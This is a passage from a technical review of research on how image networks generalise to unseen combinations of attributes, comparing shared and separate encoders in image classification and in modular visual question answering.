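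Category and viewpoint are a difficult pair because both affect the same pixels. Turning a car changes its outline, and so does replacing it with a different model of car. Most of the failures that Montero and colleagues found in autoencoders involved pairs of this kind.

### Four grids of categories and viewpoints

The main experiments use four image sets. Each forms a square grid, so that the two tasks have the same number of possible answers.

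| Image set | Categories | Viewpoints | Combinations | Held out | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Position | 9 handwritten digits | 9 positions in the picture | 81 | 9 | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | 9 handwritten digits | 9 sizes | 81 | 9 | 54,000 |
| iLab-2M | 6 kinds of toy vehicle | 6 angles on a turntable | 36 | 6 | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars | 5 car models | 5 ranges of angle, from front to side | 25 | 5 | 3,400 |

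In the two sets of digits, "viewpoint" is used loosely to mean position or size. The iLab-2M pictures are photographs of toy buses, cars, helicopters, monster trucks, planes and tanks, with several toys of each kind and varied backgrounds. Madan and colleagues made Biased-Cars because existing sets of rendered street scenes did not give them enough control over which combinations appeared. They rendered its pictures with software that simulates the path of light through a city. The cars have four paint colours and stand at different distances from the camera, and trees, pedestrians or street furniture sometimes hide part of them.

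The held-out cells include exactly one from each row and one from each column, and they are the same for every network tested on that image set. The training sets cover progressively more of the remaining cells, always with equal numbers in every row and column.

The total number of training pictures stays constant as the number of combinations increases, because extra pictures might improve accuracy on their own. In Biased-Cars, 3,400 pictures provide 340 of each combination if training covers 10 combinations, and 170 of each if it covers 20. Madan and colleagues chose the totals by adding pictures until accuracy on unseen combinations levelled off. They also trained every network from scratch so that biases in an earlier training set could not affect the results.

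Training on more combinations also weakens the misleading correlation between car model and viewpoint that the missing ones create. With 10 of the 25 car combinations in training, guessing the car model from the viewpoint alone is right half the time. With 20, it is right a quarter of the time, little better than the one in five expected by chance.

The score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies, $\sqrt{A_{\text{category}} \times A_{\text{viewpoint}}}$, so accuracies of 90% and 40% give 60%. This is more lenient than exact-match accuracy, so figures on the two scales are not comparable. A network that has only memorised combinations, and so gets one of its two answers wrong on every unseen combination, could still score 50%, while its exact-match accuracy on those combinations would be 0%.

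### Where the networks divide

Most of the comparisons use ResNet-18, a standard image network with four blocks of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The two tasks share all four blocks in the Shared design and none in Separate. In the intermediate designs, Split-1, Split-2 and Split-3, they share the first one, two and three blocks respectively.

Madan and colleagues also tried weighting the Shared network's two losses unequally, but the unweighted sum produced the best geometric mean. Poorly balanced losses are therefore unlikely to explain why the Shared network did worse on unseen combinations.

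### Opposite rankings on seen and unseen combinations

Separate was much more accurate than Shared on unseen combinations in all four image sets. It was also more accurate on category and viewpoint individually, so it did not gain on one task by losing accuracy on the other. Madan and colleagues report these accuracies only as curves, so the ranking of the designs is clearer than the exact size of the gaps. They ran each experiment three times on iLab-2M and Biased-Cars and ten times on the digits.

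On iLab-2M and Biased-Cars, accuracy on unseen combinations declined gradually from Separate through the intermediate Split networks to Shared. This suggests that sharing even the first block reduces accuracy somewhat, though most of the loss comes from sharing later blocks. If the early layers only detected edges that both tasks need, sharing the first block should not have reduced accuracy.

On new pictures of familiar combinations, however, Shared matched or slightly outperformed Separate. This may explain why the designers of many vision systems came to prefer shared layers, since earlier comparisons generally tested networks on the same combinations they had trained on. In a recorded discussion of the work, Madan and colleagues say the advantage of separate networks surprised them because the older literature on learning several tasks together suggested the opposite.

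Developers usually choose between networks by testing them on held-out images from the same source as the training set. In such a test, the shared network would tie or lead slightly, but the test would not measure how much worse it is on combinations missing from that source.

Training on more combinations similarly made both designs substantially more accurate on unseen combinations and somewhat less accurate on seen ones. Madan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but it depends on the number of training pictures being fixed. Each added combination leaves fewer examples of the others, and the test on seen combinations also becomes more varied. A larger training set might avoid much of the loss. It is less likely to remove the trade-off between designs, because Shared and Separate were trained on the same pictures.

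Accuracy on a single task sometimes dipped when training covered more of the grid, even though the geometric mean kept rising. Madan and colleagues attribute the dips to the random choice of cells.

Madan and colleagues also found that training on less similar but more diverse pictures worked better than training on pictures very similar to those in the test. This fits poorly with the idea, which Montero and colleagues proposed for autoencoders, that networks generalise only by overall similarity to their training pictures. In later work, shared networks have generalised much better with varied training data.

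### Network size and other explanations

Two networks have twice as many neurons as one, so Separate might have performed better because it was larger. Madan and colleagues tested this by changing the number of neurons in every layer. The table gives the size of each network relative to the ordinary Shared one. The figures for weights are approximate and are based on the fact that the number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the product of its input and output widths.

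| Network | Width of each branch | Total neurons | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared-Wide | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared Four Times | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Separate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate Half | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Separate One Fourth | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Network size cannot account for the advantage of separate networks. Shared-Wide has as many neurons as Separate, yet it did about as well as the ordinary Shared network. The most unequal comparison was between Separate One Fourth and Shared Four Times on Biased-Cars. The separate networks had an eighth of the neurons and, by the estimate in the table, less than a hundredth of the weights, but they were still much better on unseen combinations.

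The result also did not depend on ResNet-18. Separate beat Shared on iLab-2M and Biased-Cars with four other standard architectures (ResNeXt, WideResNet, Inception v3 and DenseNet). It also beat Shared on a set of rotated digits with two networks designed to handle rotation, one spherical and one icosahedral. Rotating the input to such a network changes its internal code in a predictable way, so separating the tasks helped even when the architecture already contained some of the regularity that an ordinary network has to learn.

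Madan and colleagues also tested whether the two tasks interfere because the shared encoder has to serve both from the start. They trained the shared layers on one task first, then trained the other task from the resulting features. Separate did better whichever task came first, so competition between the two losses at every step of training does not fully explain the shared network's worse performance.

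The ranking of the designs stayed the same when the number of training pictures changed. It also held on a sixth image set, UIUC 3D, which contains photographs of everyday objects, but every design had low accuracy on unseen combinations there. Madan and colleagues used eight of the set's ten categories, which left 5,400 pictures for 64 combinations. The main comparisons used only 1,700 training pictures, or about 70 per combination when training covered 24 combinations. Training on all 4,500 pictures outside the test combinations did not raise accuracy much.

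One of these checks showed that recognising digits in unseen positions required a suitable architectural bias, unrelated to separation. ResNet-18 ends with a pooling step, which averages each feature over the whole picture and so makes the code less sensitive to position. When Madan and colleagues removed this step, accuracy at recognising digits in unseen positions fell to the baseline. The pooled code still contained enough information to tell where the digit was, so pooling helped digit recognition without harming the position task.

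### Specialised neurons

Madan and colleagues explain the advantage of separate networks by looking at what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that is active for Thunderbirds from every angle is *selective* for a category and *invariant* to viewpoint, and it will probably also respond to a Thunderbird from a new angle. A neuron that is active only for Thunderbirds seen from the front is selective but not invariant, so it does not help recognise one from the side.

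To measure the two properties, they average a neuron's activity over all the pictures of each combination. The result is a grid of numbers $a_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, with a row for each category $i$ and a column for each viewpoint $j$. The neuron's preferred category, $i^*$, is the row with the highest total. If $\hat{a}$ is the average activity in that row and $\bar{a}$ the average in all the other rows, selectivity for category is

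$$S_c = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}$$

This is 1 if the neuron is silent for every other category and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. Invariance to viewpoint depends only on the preferred row:

$$I_v = 1 - \left(\max_j a_{i^*j} - \min_j a_{i^*j}\right)$$

It is 1 if the activity is the same from every viewpoint. Swapping rows and columns gives the selectivity for viewpoint, $S_v$, and the invariance to category, $I_c$. A neuron with $S_c > S_v$ counts as a category neuron, and any other as a viewpoint neuron. The specialisation score of a category neuron is the geometric mean

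$$\Gamma = \sqrt{S_c \, I_v}$$

and that of a viewpoint neuron is $\sqrt{S_v \, I_c}$.

Take a neuron with these average activities:

| | Front | Between | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thunderbird** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Lancer** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Third model** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The preferred category is the Thunderbird, with $\hat{a} = 0.8$ and $\bar{a} = 0.2$. Selectivity is therefore $(0.8 - 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6$. Invariance is $1 - (0.9 - 0.7) = 0.8$, and specialisation is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.69.

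The same neuron would be nearly useless for recognising viewpoints. It responds only slightly more to front views than to the others, so its viewpoint selectivity is 0.06. Its activity for front views ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the car, so its invariance to category is 0.3. It would score about 0.14 as a viewpoint neuron. A neuron that is strongly selective for category cannot also be invariant to category, so a network that performs both tasks needs two kinds of specialised neuron.

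The geometric mean is also low for neurons that respond to a single combination. If a neuron has an activity of 1 for Thunderbirds from the front and 0 for everything else, its selectivity is 1 but its invariance is 0, so its specialisation is also 0. Such a neuron can help with both tasks in training, like a feature that responds to green cubes as a unit, but it doesn't help identify a Thunderbird from the side.

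Before calculating the scores, Madan and colleagues rescale each grid so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For the neuron in the table, the 0.2s become 0, selectivity rises to 1, invariance falls to 0.71, and specialisation comes to 0.85. Because the rescaling removes constant background activity, many neurons with one clear preference will have high selectivity. This may partly explain why, on Biased-Cars, Shared and Separate differed much more in invariance than in selectivity.

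In the Separate design, every neuron in the last convolutional layer of the category network was a category neuron, and every one in the viewpoint network was a viewpoint neuron. The Shared network developed both kinds in roughly equal numbers. The balance shifted if one task had more weight in the loss. When training covered few combinations, the easier task tended to have more of the neurons.

The Shared network's neurons specialised in category or viewpoint to some extent, but their median specialisation score was lower than in the Separate network. In both designs, the score rose as training covered more combinations. Specialisation also increased from layer to layer, more steeply in the Separate network. All these patterns match those for accuracy on unseen combinations. Madan and colleagues suggest that a separate branch can specialise more because it does not have to preserve information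 about the other task.

Shared Four Times could in principle contain both branches of Separate One Fourth side by side, so a lack of neurons does not explain its weaker generalisation. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512 neurons, so this layer has 128 in each branch of Separate One Fourth and 2,048 in Shared Four Times. Training evidently does not produce the side-by-side arrangement, even though it would do better on unseen combinations. A likely reason is that the training loss does not favour it, because mixed features work at least as well on the training combinations.

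Sharing could also do harm by making the viewpoint easily available to the category head. A shared code has to contain the viewpoint for the viewpoint head, and the category head can then use it as a clue to the category, which works in training but misleads on the held-out cells. A separate category network can use the same correlation, but it has to learn to detect the viewpoint for that purpose alone. This would explain why separate networks also do badly when training covers few combinations, though none of the experiments isolates this effect.

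### Does specialisation cause the generalisation?

Specialisation and accuracy on unseen combinations rise together, but separating the networks or adding combinations to the training data also changes many other things. Madan and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. To show that specialised neurons cause better generalisation, an experiment would have to change specialisation directly while keeping the data and architecture the same.

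A follow-up by some of the same researchers comes close. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022), in *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, trained ResNet-18 to recognise categories only, and added a term to the loss that rewards invariance:

$$L = L_{\text{category}} + \lambda \, \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert_2$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two training pictures of the same category, $g$ is the activity of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The two pictures often differ in viewpoint or lighting, so the network can lower the extra loss by responding to both the same way. Sakai and colleagues tested this on four image sets (digits in different positions, the iLab toys, a new set of rendered cars, and household goods under different lighting), each with three levels of variety in training.

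The added term raised the combined score for selectivity and invariance in 10 of the 12 cases compared with ordinary training, and accuracy on unseen combinations rose in all ten. This is the best evidence that invariance contributes to generalisation, because the data and the architecture did not change.

It still leaves some doubt. The term makes all pictures of a category more alike in the code, including those that differ in ways unrelated to viewpoint, so it changes more than the property of interest. Sakai and colleagues also chose the settings for every method, including ordinary training, by their accuracy on unseen combinations in a separate trial, which a developer without pictures of those combinations could not do.

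Two other methods in the same study improved accuracy without targeting invariance: training for up to 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, and adjusting a setting of batch normalisation, a step that rescales activity inside the network. Across all the methods, image sets and levels of variety, the invariance score correlated with accuracy on unseen combinations at 0.89, which suggests that more invariant neurons help. But accuracy also rose in six of the ten cases where a method did not raise the score, so networks can improve without becoming more invariant.

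The longer training raised accuracy on unseen combinations by as much as 22.2 percentage points, in some cases long after accuracy on seen ones had levelled off. Stopping too early could therefore bias the comparison between Shared and Separate against whichever design learns more slowly. Madan and colleagues chose stopping points at which accuracy on unseen combinations had converged (200 passes for Biased-Cars, 50 for iLab-2M and 5 for the digits), so early stopping is less likely to explain the difference between the two designs.

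The evidence on selectivity is less favourable. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss that directly raised or lowered neurons' selectivity for particular categories. Lowering selectivity improved the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With a similar network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, while cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy for every network and image set.

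These results show that a network can recognise categories well with hardly any selective neurons, perhaps because the information lies in patterns across many neurons. Saha and colleagues found such patterns in networks whose individual neurons contributed to several tasks, and a score based on single neurons would miss them. The results do not refute the specialisation account, however, because the tests used new pictures of the kind seen in training, and Madan and colleagues had found that what helps on unseen combinations can slightly hurt on seen ones.

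Invariance may not be necessary either. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) tests a related case, where networks are trained on some categories with a transformation and others without it. As training included more transformed categories, the networks became more invariant and better at recognising transformed images of the remaining categories. For some transformations, including geometric ones, the networks were robust without invariant neurons, but the study does not establish the mechanism.

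None of these experiments tests whether specialisation explains the gap between Shared and Separate. Sakai and colleagues trained their networks on a single task. In a shared network, their term would work against the viewpoint head, which depends on the differences that the term suppresses. A more decisive experiment would be to train half of the shared neurons to be invariant to viewpoint and the other half to category, and then check whether the shared network performs as well as Separate.

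### Two tasks, one object and evenly spaced gaps

All these comparisons involve only two tasks. Madan and colleagues leave open what happens with more tasks, when separate networks require more resources and a shared network has to meet more demands at once. Camposampiero and colleagues later tested an improved separate model on three to six attributes.

Each picture also has only one object to classify. The streets in Biased-Cars contain pedestrians and other clutter, but never a second car with its own model and angle. If a scene had several objects to classify, the system would have to match each category to its viewpoint. Completely separate networks have no obvious way to do this, because neither has access to the other's output.

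The objects are also rigid. A person or an animal can take many postures from the same viewpoint, which adds another factor to the grid. Symmetric objects are a different problem because they look the same from several angles, so they have fewer distinct viewpoints than viewpoint labels.

Every category and every viewpoint in the grid has the same number of combinations missing from training, whereas in an ordinary collection of photographs some cars might appear from all sides and others from only one. Madan and colleagues leave uneven gaps as a question for later work. Their missing views are also scattered across the grid. With 20 of the 25 combinations in training, each car appears from four of the five angles, and the missing angle often lies between two familiar ones. The autoencoders of Montero and colleagues also did better at this kind of interpolation than at filling in a whole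 missing region.

One supplementary experiment did leave out a whole region. Madan and colleagues trained networks on front-to-side views of the five cars, then tested how well they identified the models in side-to-back views, which were absent from training. They also tested how well the networks identified the viewpoint of four car models that were missing from training. In both tests, the correct answers were labels the networks had seen in training, and only the other factor was new. Separate again did better than Shared, and more varied training helped both.

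## How finely to divide the image encoder: evidence from visual question answering

Madan and colleagues gave each task its own network, but a task can be divided further. Colour recognition, for example, could have separate encoders for red, green and blue. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) tested how fine the division should be. Dividing the image encoder improved accuracy on unseen combinations more reliably than dividing later parts of the network. On the simplest task, one encoder per attribute also worked better than one per attribute value. But the divided encoder did worse when the questions took a new form.

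### Neural module networks

In visual question answering, a system receives a picture and a question about it. A *neural module network* turns the question into a short program and runs each step with a small network, called a module. For example, *Learning to Reason* (2017) breaks the question of whether a picture has as many balls as boxes into finding the balls, finding the boxes, counting both and comparing the counts. A new question can reuse the same modules in a different order.

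D'Amario and colleagues studied networks with three stages. An image encoder turns the pixels into a code, intermediate modules carry out the steps of a program, and a classifier turns their output into an answer. Normally another component writes the program from the question, but they supplied the correct program for every question so that misread questions could not affect the results.

Each stage can have one module for everything, one for each group of related sub-tasks, or one for each sub-task, such as detecting red. An intermediate module that serves several sub-tasks needs a signal telling it which one to perform. With a single shared module, the output for sub-task $k$ is

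$$f(k, s_x, s_y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 * (\gamma_k \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 * [s_x; s_y] + b_2)) + b_1\big)$$

Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the inputs, $*$ is a convolution, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights $W$ and $b$ are the same for every sub-task. Only $\gamma_k$ differs. It is a learned list of numbers that strengthens some features inside the module and weakens others. The image encoder receives no such signal, so a shared encoder produces the same code for an image whatever the question.

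### One question under three arrangements

The question "Is the object red?" has a program with one step, "red". If every stage is shared, a single encoder processes the picture, a single module receives the encoder's output and the $\gamma$ for red, and a single classifier outputs yes or no. The network uses the same weights for "Is the object a 7?", with a different $\gamma$.

With grouped modules, the picture goes through a colour encoder, a colour module and a colour classifier. These weights are shared by questions about red, green or blue, but not questions about digits. In the finest division, red has its own encoder, module and classifier, which train only on questions about red.

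The table shows how this applies to the encoder in the simplest task, which has 21 possible questions and 210,000 training examples. The example counts assume the questions are equally common, and the weights follow from the encoder's six layers.

| Division of the encoder | Encoders | Training examples for the one that handles red | Total encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 1 | 210,000 | 0.19 million |
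| One per group | 4 | 50,000 | 0.74 million |
| One per sub-task | 21 | 10,000 | 3.9 million |

The grouped arrangement has one encoder per attribute, like the separate networks of Madan and colleagues. The finest has one per attribute value.

### Digits with four attributes

The main experiments use handwritten digits from 0 to 9 in five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness, which gives 21 attribute values and 450 combinations. All questions have yes-or-no answers, with equal numbers of each, so guessing is right half the time.

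| Task | Pictures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute extraction, one object | one digit | Is the object blue? |
| Attribute extraction, several objects | two digits together | Is there a green object? |
| Attribute comparison | two digits in separate pictures | Are they the same colour? |
| Spatial comparison | two digits together | Is the green object left of the 2? |

D'Amario and colleagues drew the training combinations at random, requiring every attribute value to appear in at least *r* of them, with *r* ranging from 1 to 20. Because each combination contains only one digit, *r* = 1 requires at least 10 of the 450 combinations and *r* = 20 at least 200. The number of training examples was the same for every *r*. The test used 42,000 examples of combinations absent from training. D'Amario and colleagues chose the training settings using only accuracy on familiar combinations.

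All the designs did about equally well on familiar combinations and much worse on unseen ones, though training on more combinations helped. The networks divided at all three stages, whether by group or by sub-task, were the most accurate on unseen combinations in all four tasks. D'Amario and colleagues plot these accuracies as bars, so the order of the designs is easier to read than the exact differences.

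Two of the networks differed only in their encoder, which was shared in one and grouped in the other. Both had grouped intermediate modules and grouped classifiers. The network with the grouped encoder was consistently better on unseen combinations. By contrast, giving every sub-task its own intermediate module while sharing the encoder and classifier generally made no difference. This fits Montero and colleagues' finding that encoders misplace unseen combinations. If the encoder misrepresents a red 7, a better module later in the network may be unable to correct the error.

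Batch normalisation also improved attribute extraction, but by much less than dividing the encoder.

Dividing the intermediate modules did help in another test, SQOOP, whose questions are about the relative positions of characters, such as whether D is left of G. The test questions compare pairs that no training question compared. In the harder version, where each picture contains only the two characters in the question, a network with one intermediate module per sub-task scored 88.5%, against 84% for one with a shared module. In the original version, with five characters per picture, both scored above 99%. SQOOP tests new pairs of objects rather than new combinations of attributes in one object, which may be why a later stage mattered more.

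### Why one encoder per value can be too many

The grouped network most clearly outperforms the most finely divided one at extracting an attribute from a single object. The two did about equally well at attribute comparison, but that result is weak evidence about how finely to divide the encoder. The first steps in that test are "colour", "size", "brightness" and "digit", so each group contains one sub-task, and both designs use the same four encoders and differ only in later stages.

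A simple shortage of examples is unlikely to explain why the finest division can do worse, even though the red encoder trains on a fifth as many examples as the colour encoder. When D'Amario and colleagues trained on ten times as many examples of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations did not rise, and the grouped network still did best at extracting attributes from one object. By the estimate in the table, the red encoder now had about 100,000 examples, twice as many as the colour encoder had in the original experiment. However, this check used only one run, and the extra examples added no variety, so the red encoder still had few kinds of red object to learn from.

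Another possible reason is that a separate red encoder cannot share features with the encoders for other colours. Suppose every red object in training is a 3 or a 7. The red encoder could lower its error by detecting the strokes of those two digits. A single encoder for all five colours would have to detect a different set of strokes for each colour, whereas a few features for hue would work for all five. This is conjecture, because none of the experiments with digits examined which features the encoders had learned.

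A later experiment casts some doubt on it. Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, built their modules from transformers, networks that use attention to combine information from different parts of the input. They compared four ways of assigning 26 sub-tasks to modules, and tested them on new types of question:

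| Assignment of modules | Modules | Accuracy on new question types |
|---|---|---|
| One per sub-task | 26 | 90.9% |
| One per group of related sub-tasks | 12 | 93.7% |
| One per random group | 12 | 93.0% |
| By position in the program, whatever the sub-task | 12 | 68.4% |

Grouping sub-tasks again worked better than the finest division, but random groups did nearly as well as groups of related sub-tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from having fewer, more widely used modules, rather than from features shared by similar sub-tasks. The last row shows that modules still need to specialise. This evidence is indirect, because Yamada and colleagues grouped intermediate modules rather than encoders, and tested new questions rather than new attribute combinations.

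The case for a middle degree of division is therefore reasonably good, but why it helps is unsettled. D'Amario and colleagues also grouped only values of the same attribute, so they did not test whether two related attributes, such as colour and brightness, would do better sharing one encoder.

The groups were chosen by hand, and learning them during training may be difficult. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) cites studies in which networks that select their own modules trained unstably or used the modules poorly.

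### Cubes and cylinders in new colours

CLEVR-CoGenT is a version of the CLEVR image set that tests models on new combinations of shape and colour. In the training pictures, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swap these two sets of colours. Spheres can have any colour in both the training and test pictures. According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), many models with almost perfect scores on ordinary CLEVR did substantially worse after the swap.

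D'Amario and colleagues modified Vector-NMN, an existing neural module network, by replacing its image encoder with eight, including one each for colour, shape, size and material. A program might find the brown cube, find another cube of the same size and report its colour. In an illustration they give, the step that looks for brown receives its code from the colour encoder, and the step that looks for cubes from the shape encoder.

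The division was fairly shallow because each of the eight encoders had only two layers and all of them started from the same features, taken from a large network pretrained on photographs. The later stages were also shared, as in Attribute Invariant Networks. The table gives mean accuracies over five runs.

| Test | Shared encoder | Grouped encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations, all questions | 98.0% | 94.4% |
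| Swapped colours, all questions | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| Swapped colours: name the shape | 40% | 52% |
| Swapped colours: name the colour | 60% | 67% |
| Swapped colours: are the sizes equal? | 75% | 88% |
| Swapped colours: are the materials equal? | 74% | 84% |
| Swapped colours: count the objects | 70% | 71% |
| Swapped colours: are the shapes equal? | 89% | 79% |

Grouping the encoders gained 4.1 points on the swapped colours but lost 3.6 on familiar combinations. Madan and colleagues' separate networks had a similar trade-off. Even with grouped encoders, the network identified barely half of the shapes correctly, although there were only three options.

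The fall on the last question may be a sign of progress. A network that tells cubes from cylinders by colour alone will call every cube in the test a cylinder and every cylinder a cube, but it can still tell whether two shapes are the same because its mistake is consistent. FiLM, which has no separate modules, fits this pattern even better, scoring 36% on naming shapes and 97% on comparing them. If grouping made the network rely on colour only some of the time, it would name shapes more accurately, but its mistakes would be less consistent, which could lower its score on comparing them. D'Amario and colleagues did not test this explanation.

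### New combinations and new questions

Grouping the encoder lowered Vector-NMN's accuracy on all seven question types in CLOSURE, a test that combines familiar steps into new types of question. Average accuracy fell from 94.4% to 80.6%, and accuracy on one type involving "or" fell from 91.5% to 70.3%. For this test, the networks trained on ordinary CLEVR, which does not restrict how shape and colour combine.

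D'Amario and colleagues suggest that more modules allow more possible networks, so an unfamiliar program can produce a network that differs more from those in training. They say this possible explanation needs further study.

Yamada and colleagues found the reverse when they divided the later stages of a transformer. Their baseline received the correct program but used the same 12 layers for every question.

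| Change to the network | Swapped colours (CoGenT) | New question types (CLOSURE) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector-NMN: shared encoder to grouped encoders | 73.2% → 77.3% | 94.4% → 80.6% |
| Transformer: shared layers to one module per sub-task | 81.7% → 80.6% | 64.5% → 90.9% |

It seems to matter whether the network is divided at the stage that must handle something new. An unseen combination of attributes first affects the image encoder, whereas an unfamiliar program affects how the later steps are combined. Yamada and colleagues make a similar point about their CoGenT result, noting that the modular and ordinary transformers used the same image features.

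### Later tests of the grouped encoder

Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues (2023), in *D3*, tested the grouped version of Vector-NMN again, on pictures with swapped colours and questions that combined familiar elements in new ways. For instance, networks might be trained to count objects by colour and size but never to say whether an object of that colour and size existed. Both versions received the correct programs.

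| Training questions | Shared encoder | Grouped encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with two attributes | 45.4% | 44.1% |
| The same, with 30% replaced by simple, varied questions | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Comparisons of two objects | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| The same, with 30% replaced by simple, varied questions | 83.3% | 76.2% |

The grouped encoder had no consistent advantage, and more varied questions made a larger difference than either design. The pictures and the questions both changed, so a loss on the new questions could have cancelled out a benefit on the new colour combinations.

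On a more complex test, with questions about the relative positions of several objects, the grouped version scored 67.2% against Vector-NMN's 50.9% when 90% of the training questions were simple and varied. When only 30% were, it scored 54.8% against 61.0%. The first result may overstate the grouped version's advantage, because the Vector-NMN in this comparison appears to have generated its own programs, while the grouped version was probably given correct ones.

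Rahimi and colleagues also found that separation helped the component that writes programs. Program accuracy rose by more than 40% when one stream predicted the operation, such as "filter", and another predicted its argument, such as "grey".

None of these retests is fully independent, because D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix worked on both the Yamada and Rahimi studies, and Sasaki and Boix had also worked with Madan.

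Other designs have since done better on CoGenT without dividing the encoder by attribute. Yamada and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer without programs, using features from the same kind of pretrained network as the grouped Vector-NMN. It scored 78.9% on the swapped colours, slightly above the grouped Vector-NMN's 77.3%. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) reports still better generalisation from a model based on disentanglement, which outperformed modular networks that had extra supervision.

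Changing the pretrained features raised accuracy about twice as much as grouping the encoders did. When Yamada and colleagues switched to features from an object detector trained on Visual Genome, a large set of annotated photographs, the ordinary transformer's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 87.5%. However, the detector may have learned useful combinations of shape and colour from those photographs.

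## A comparison of more than 5,000 image classifiers

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks to compare separate and shared designs on three to six attributes, where the earlier comparison had used two tasks. Their separate design, ED, was far more accurate than the shared networks when the test combinations had little in common with the training ones. When they had more in common, ED kept its lead on only three of the six image sets.

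### How much a test image shares with training

Some unseen combinations are closer to the training data than others. If a small blue cube is missing from training but small blue spheres are present, the cube shares two of its three attribute values with a training image. If training never combines any two of "small", "blue" and "cube", the cube shares only one. In earlier studies, Montero and colleagues withheld whole pairs of values, whereas Schott and colleagues withheld combinations that could match a training image in all attributes but one, so their scores are hard to compare.

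The *compositional similarity index*, $c$, puts a number on this. For each test image, count the attribute values it shares with the most similar training image. The index is the lowest such count in the test set:

$$c = \min_{y \,\in\, \text{test}} \; \max_{y' \in\, \text{train}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{I} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i = y'_i\,]$$

Here $I$ is the number of attributes to predict, $y_i$ is the value of attribute $i$, and the bracket is 1 when the values match and 0 otherwise. At $c = I$, every test combination also occurs in training, so the test is in-distribution. At $c = 0$, some test images share no attribute value with any training image, so the test requires extrapolation. Values in between test compositional generalisation.

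A lower index makes it harder for an entangled code to succeed. Suppose a network encodes shape and size together, with one feature for small cubes, another for large cubes and so on. With three attributes and $c = 2$, every pair of values occurs somewhere in training, so the network has a feature for small cubes and only has to combine it with a colour that small cubes didn't have in training. At $c = 1$, some pairs of shape and size are missing from training, and the network has no feature for them. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore treat $c = 1$ as the strict test of disentanglement, and the higher values as tests that a partly entangled network could pass.

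### Removing the corners of the grid

To build a split with a given $c$, Camposampiero and colleagues number the values of each attribute and count those at or above a chosen threshold as "high". For every set of $c + 1$ attributes, they remove all images in which every attribute in the set is high. The removed images form the test set. Each removal cuts a box-shaped corner, or orthotope, from the grid of combinations, so they call the method *orthotopic evaluation*.

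For example, three attributes (colour, shape and size) with four values each give a grid of 64 combinations. The upper two values of each attribute count as high. For $c = 1$, the procedure goes through the three pairs of attributes and removes every combination with at least two high values. For $c = 2$, there is only one set of three attributes, and the procedure removes only the combinations with three high values.

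| High values in the combination | Number of combinations | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | training | training | training |
| One | 24 | test | training | training |
| Two | 24 | test | test | training |
| Three | 8 | test | test | test |

The test set thus has 32 combinations at $c = 1$ and 8 at $c = 2$. The index $c$ describes only the hardest combinations. At $c = 1$, the eight combinations with three high values share one value with the nearest training image. The other 24 share two, so a score at $c = 1$ averages over harder and easier images.

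With fixed thresholds, a lower $c$ would also mean a smaller training set. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore adjust the thresholds for each $c$, aiming to keep about 60% of the images for training. In I-RAVEN at $c = 1$, the high values are four of the ten colours, three of the six sizes and two of the five shapes, which leaves exactly 60%. Calculating the share from the thresholds they list gives between 54% and 62% for five of the image sets at $c = 1$, but only about 32% for dSprites. At $c = 2$, dSprites keeps 62.5%, so the amount of training data may explain some of the difference between its scores at the two levels.

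The removed corners always lie at the upper end of every attribute. This makes no difference for colours, whose order is arbitrary, but it makes the test harder for size or position because a network cannot interpolate between training images on either side of the gap. Madan and colleagues, by contrast, scattered their missing cells across the grid.

### The correlation that the missing corners create

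The missing corners make the attributes correlated in training, as the missing cells in the nine-cell grid do. In the example at $c = 1$, the training set has 8 combinations with no high value, 24 with exactly one and none with two. A high colour therefore never occurs with a high shape, whereas a third of the combinations with a low colour have a high shape. The correlation between "high colour" and "high shape" is −1/3. At $c = 2$, where two high values can occur together, it is −1/6.

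The frequencies of attribute values also differ between training and test. Each attribute is high in a quarter of the training combinations at $c = 1$ and in three quarters of the test combinations. A network that has learned how common each value is in training will favour low values when a picture is unclear, which is usually wrong on the test set. The evenly spaced gaps of Madan and colleagues avoided this shift.

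Separate encoders train on the same images as a shared network, and each receives the whole image, so they can exploit the same correlation. If ED does better, cleaner data cannot be the reason.

### Testing one pair of attributes at a time

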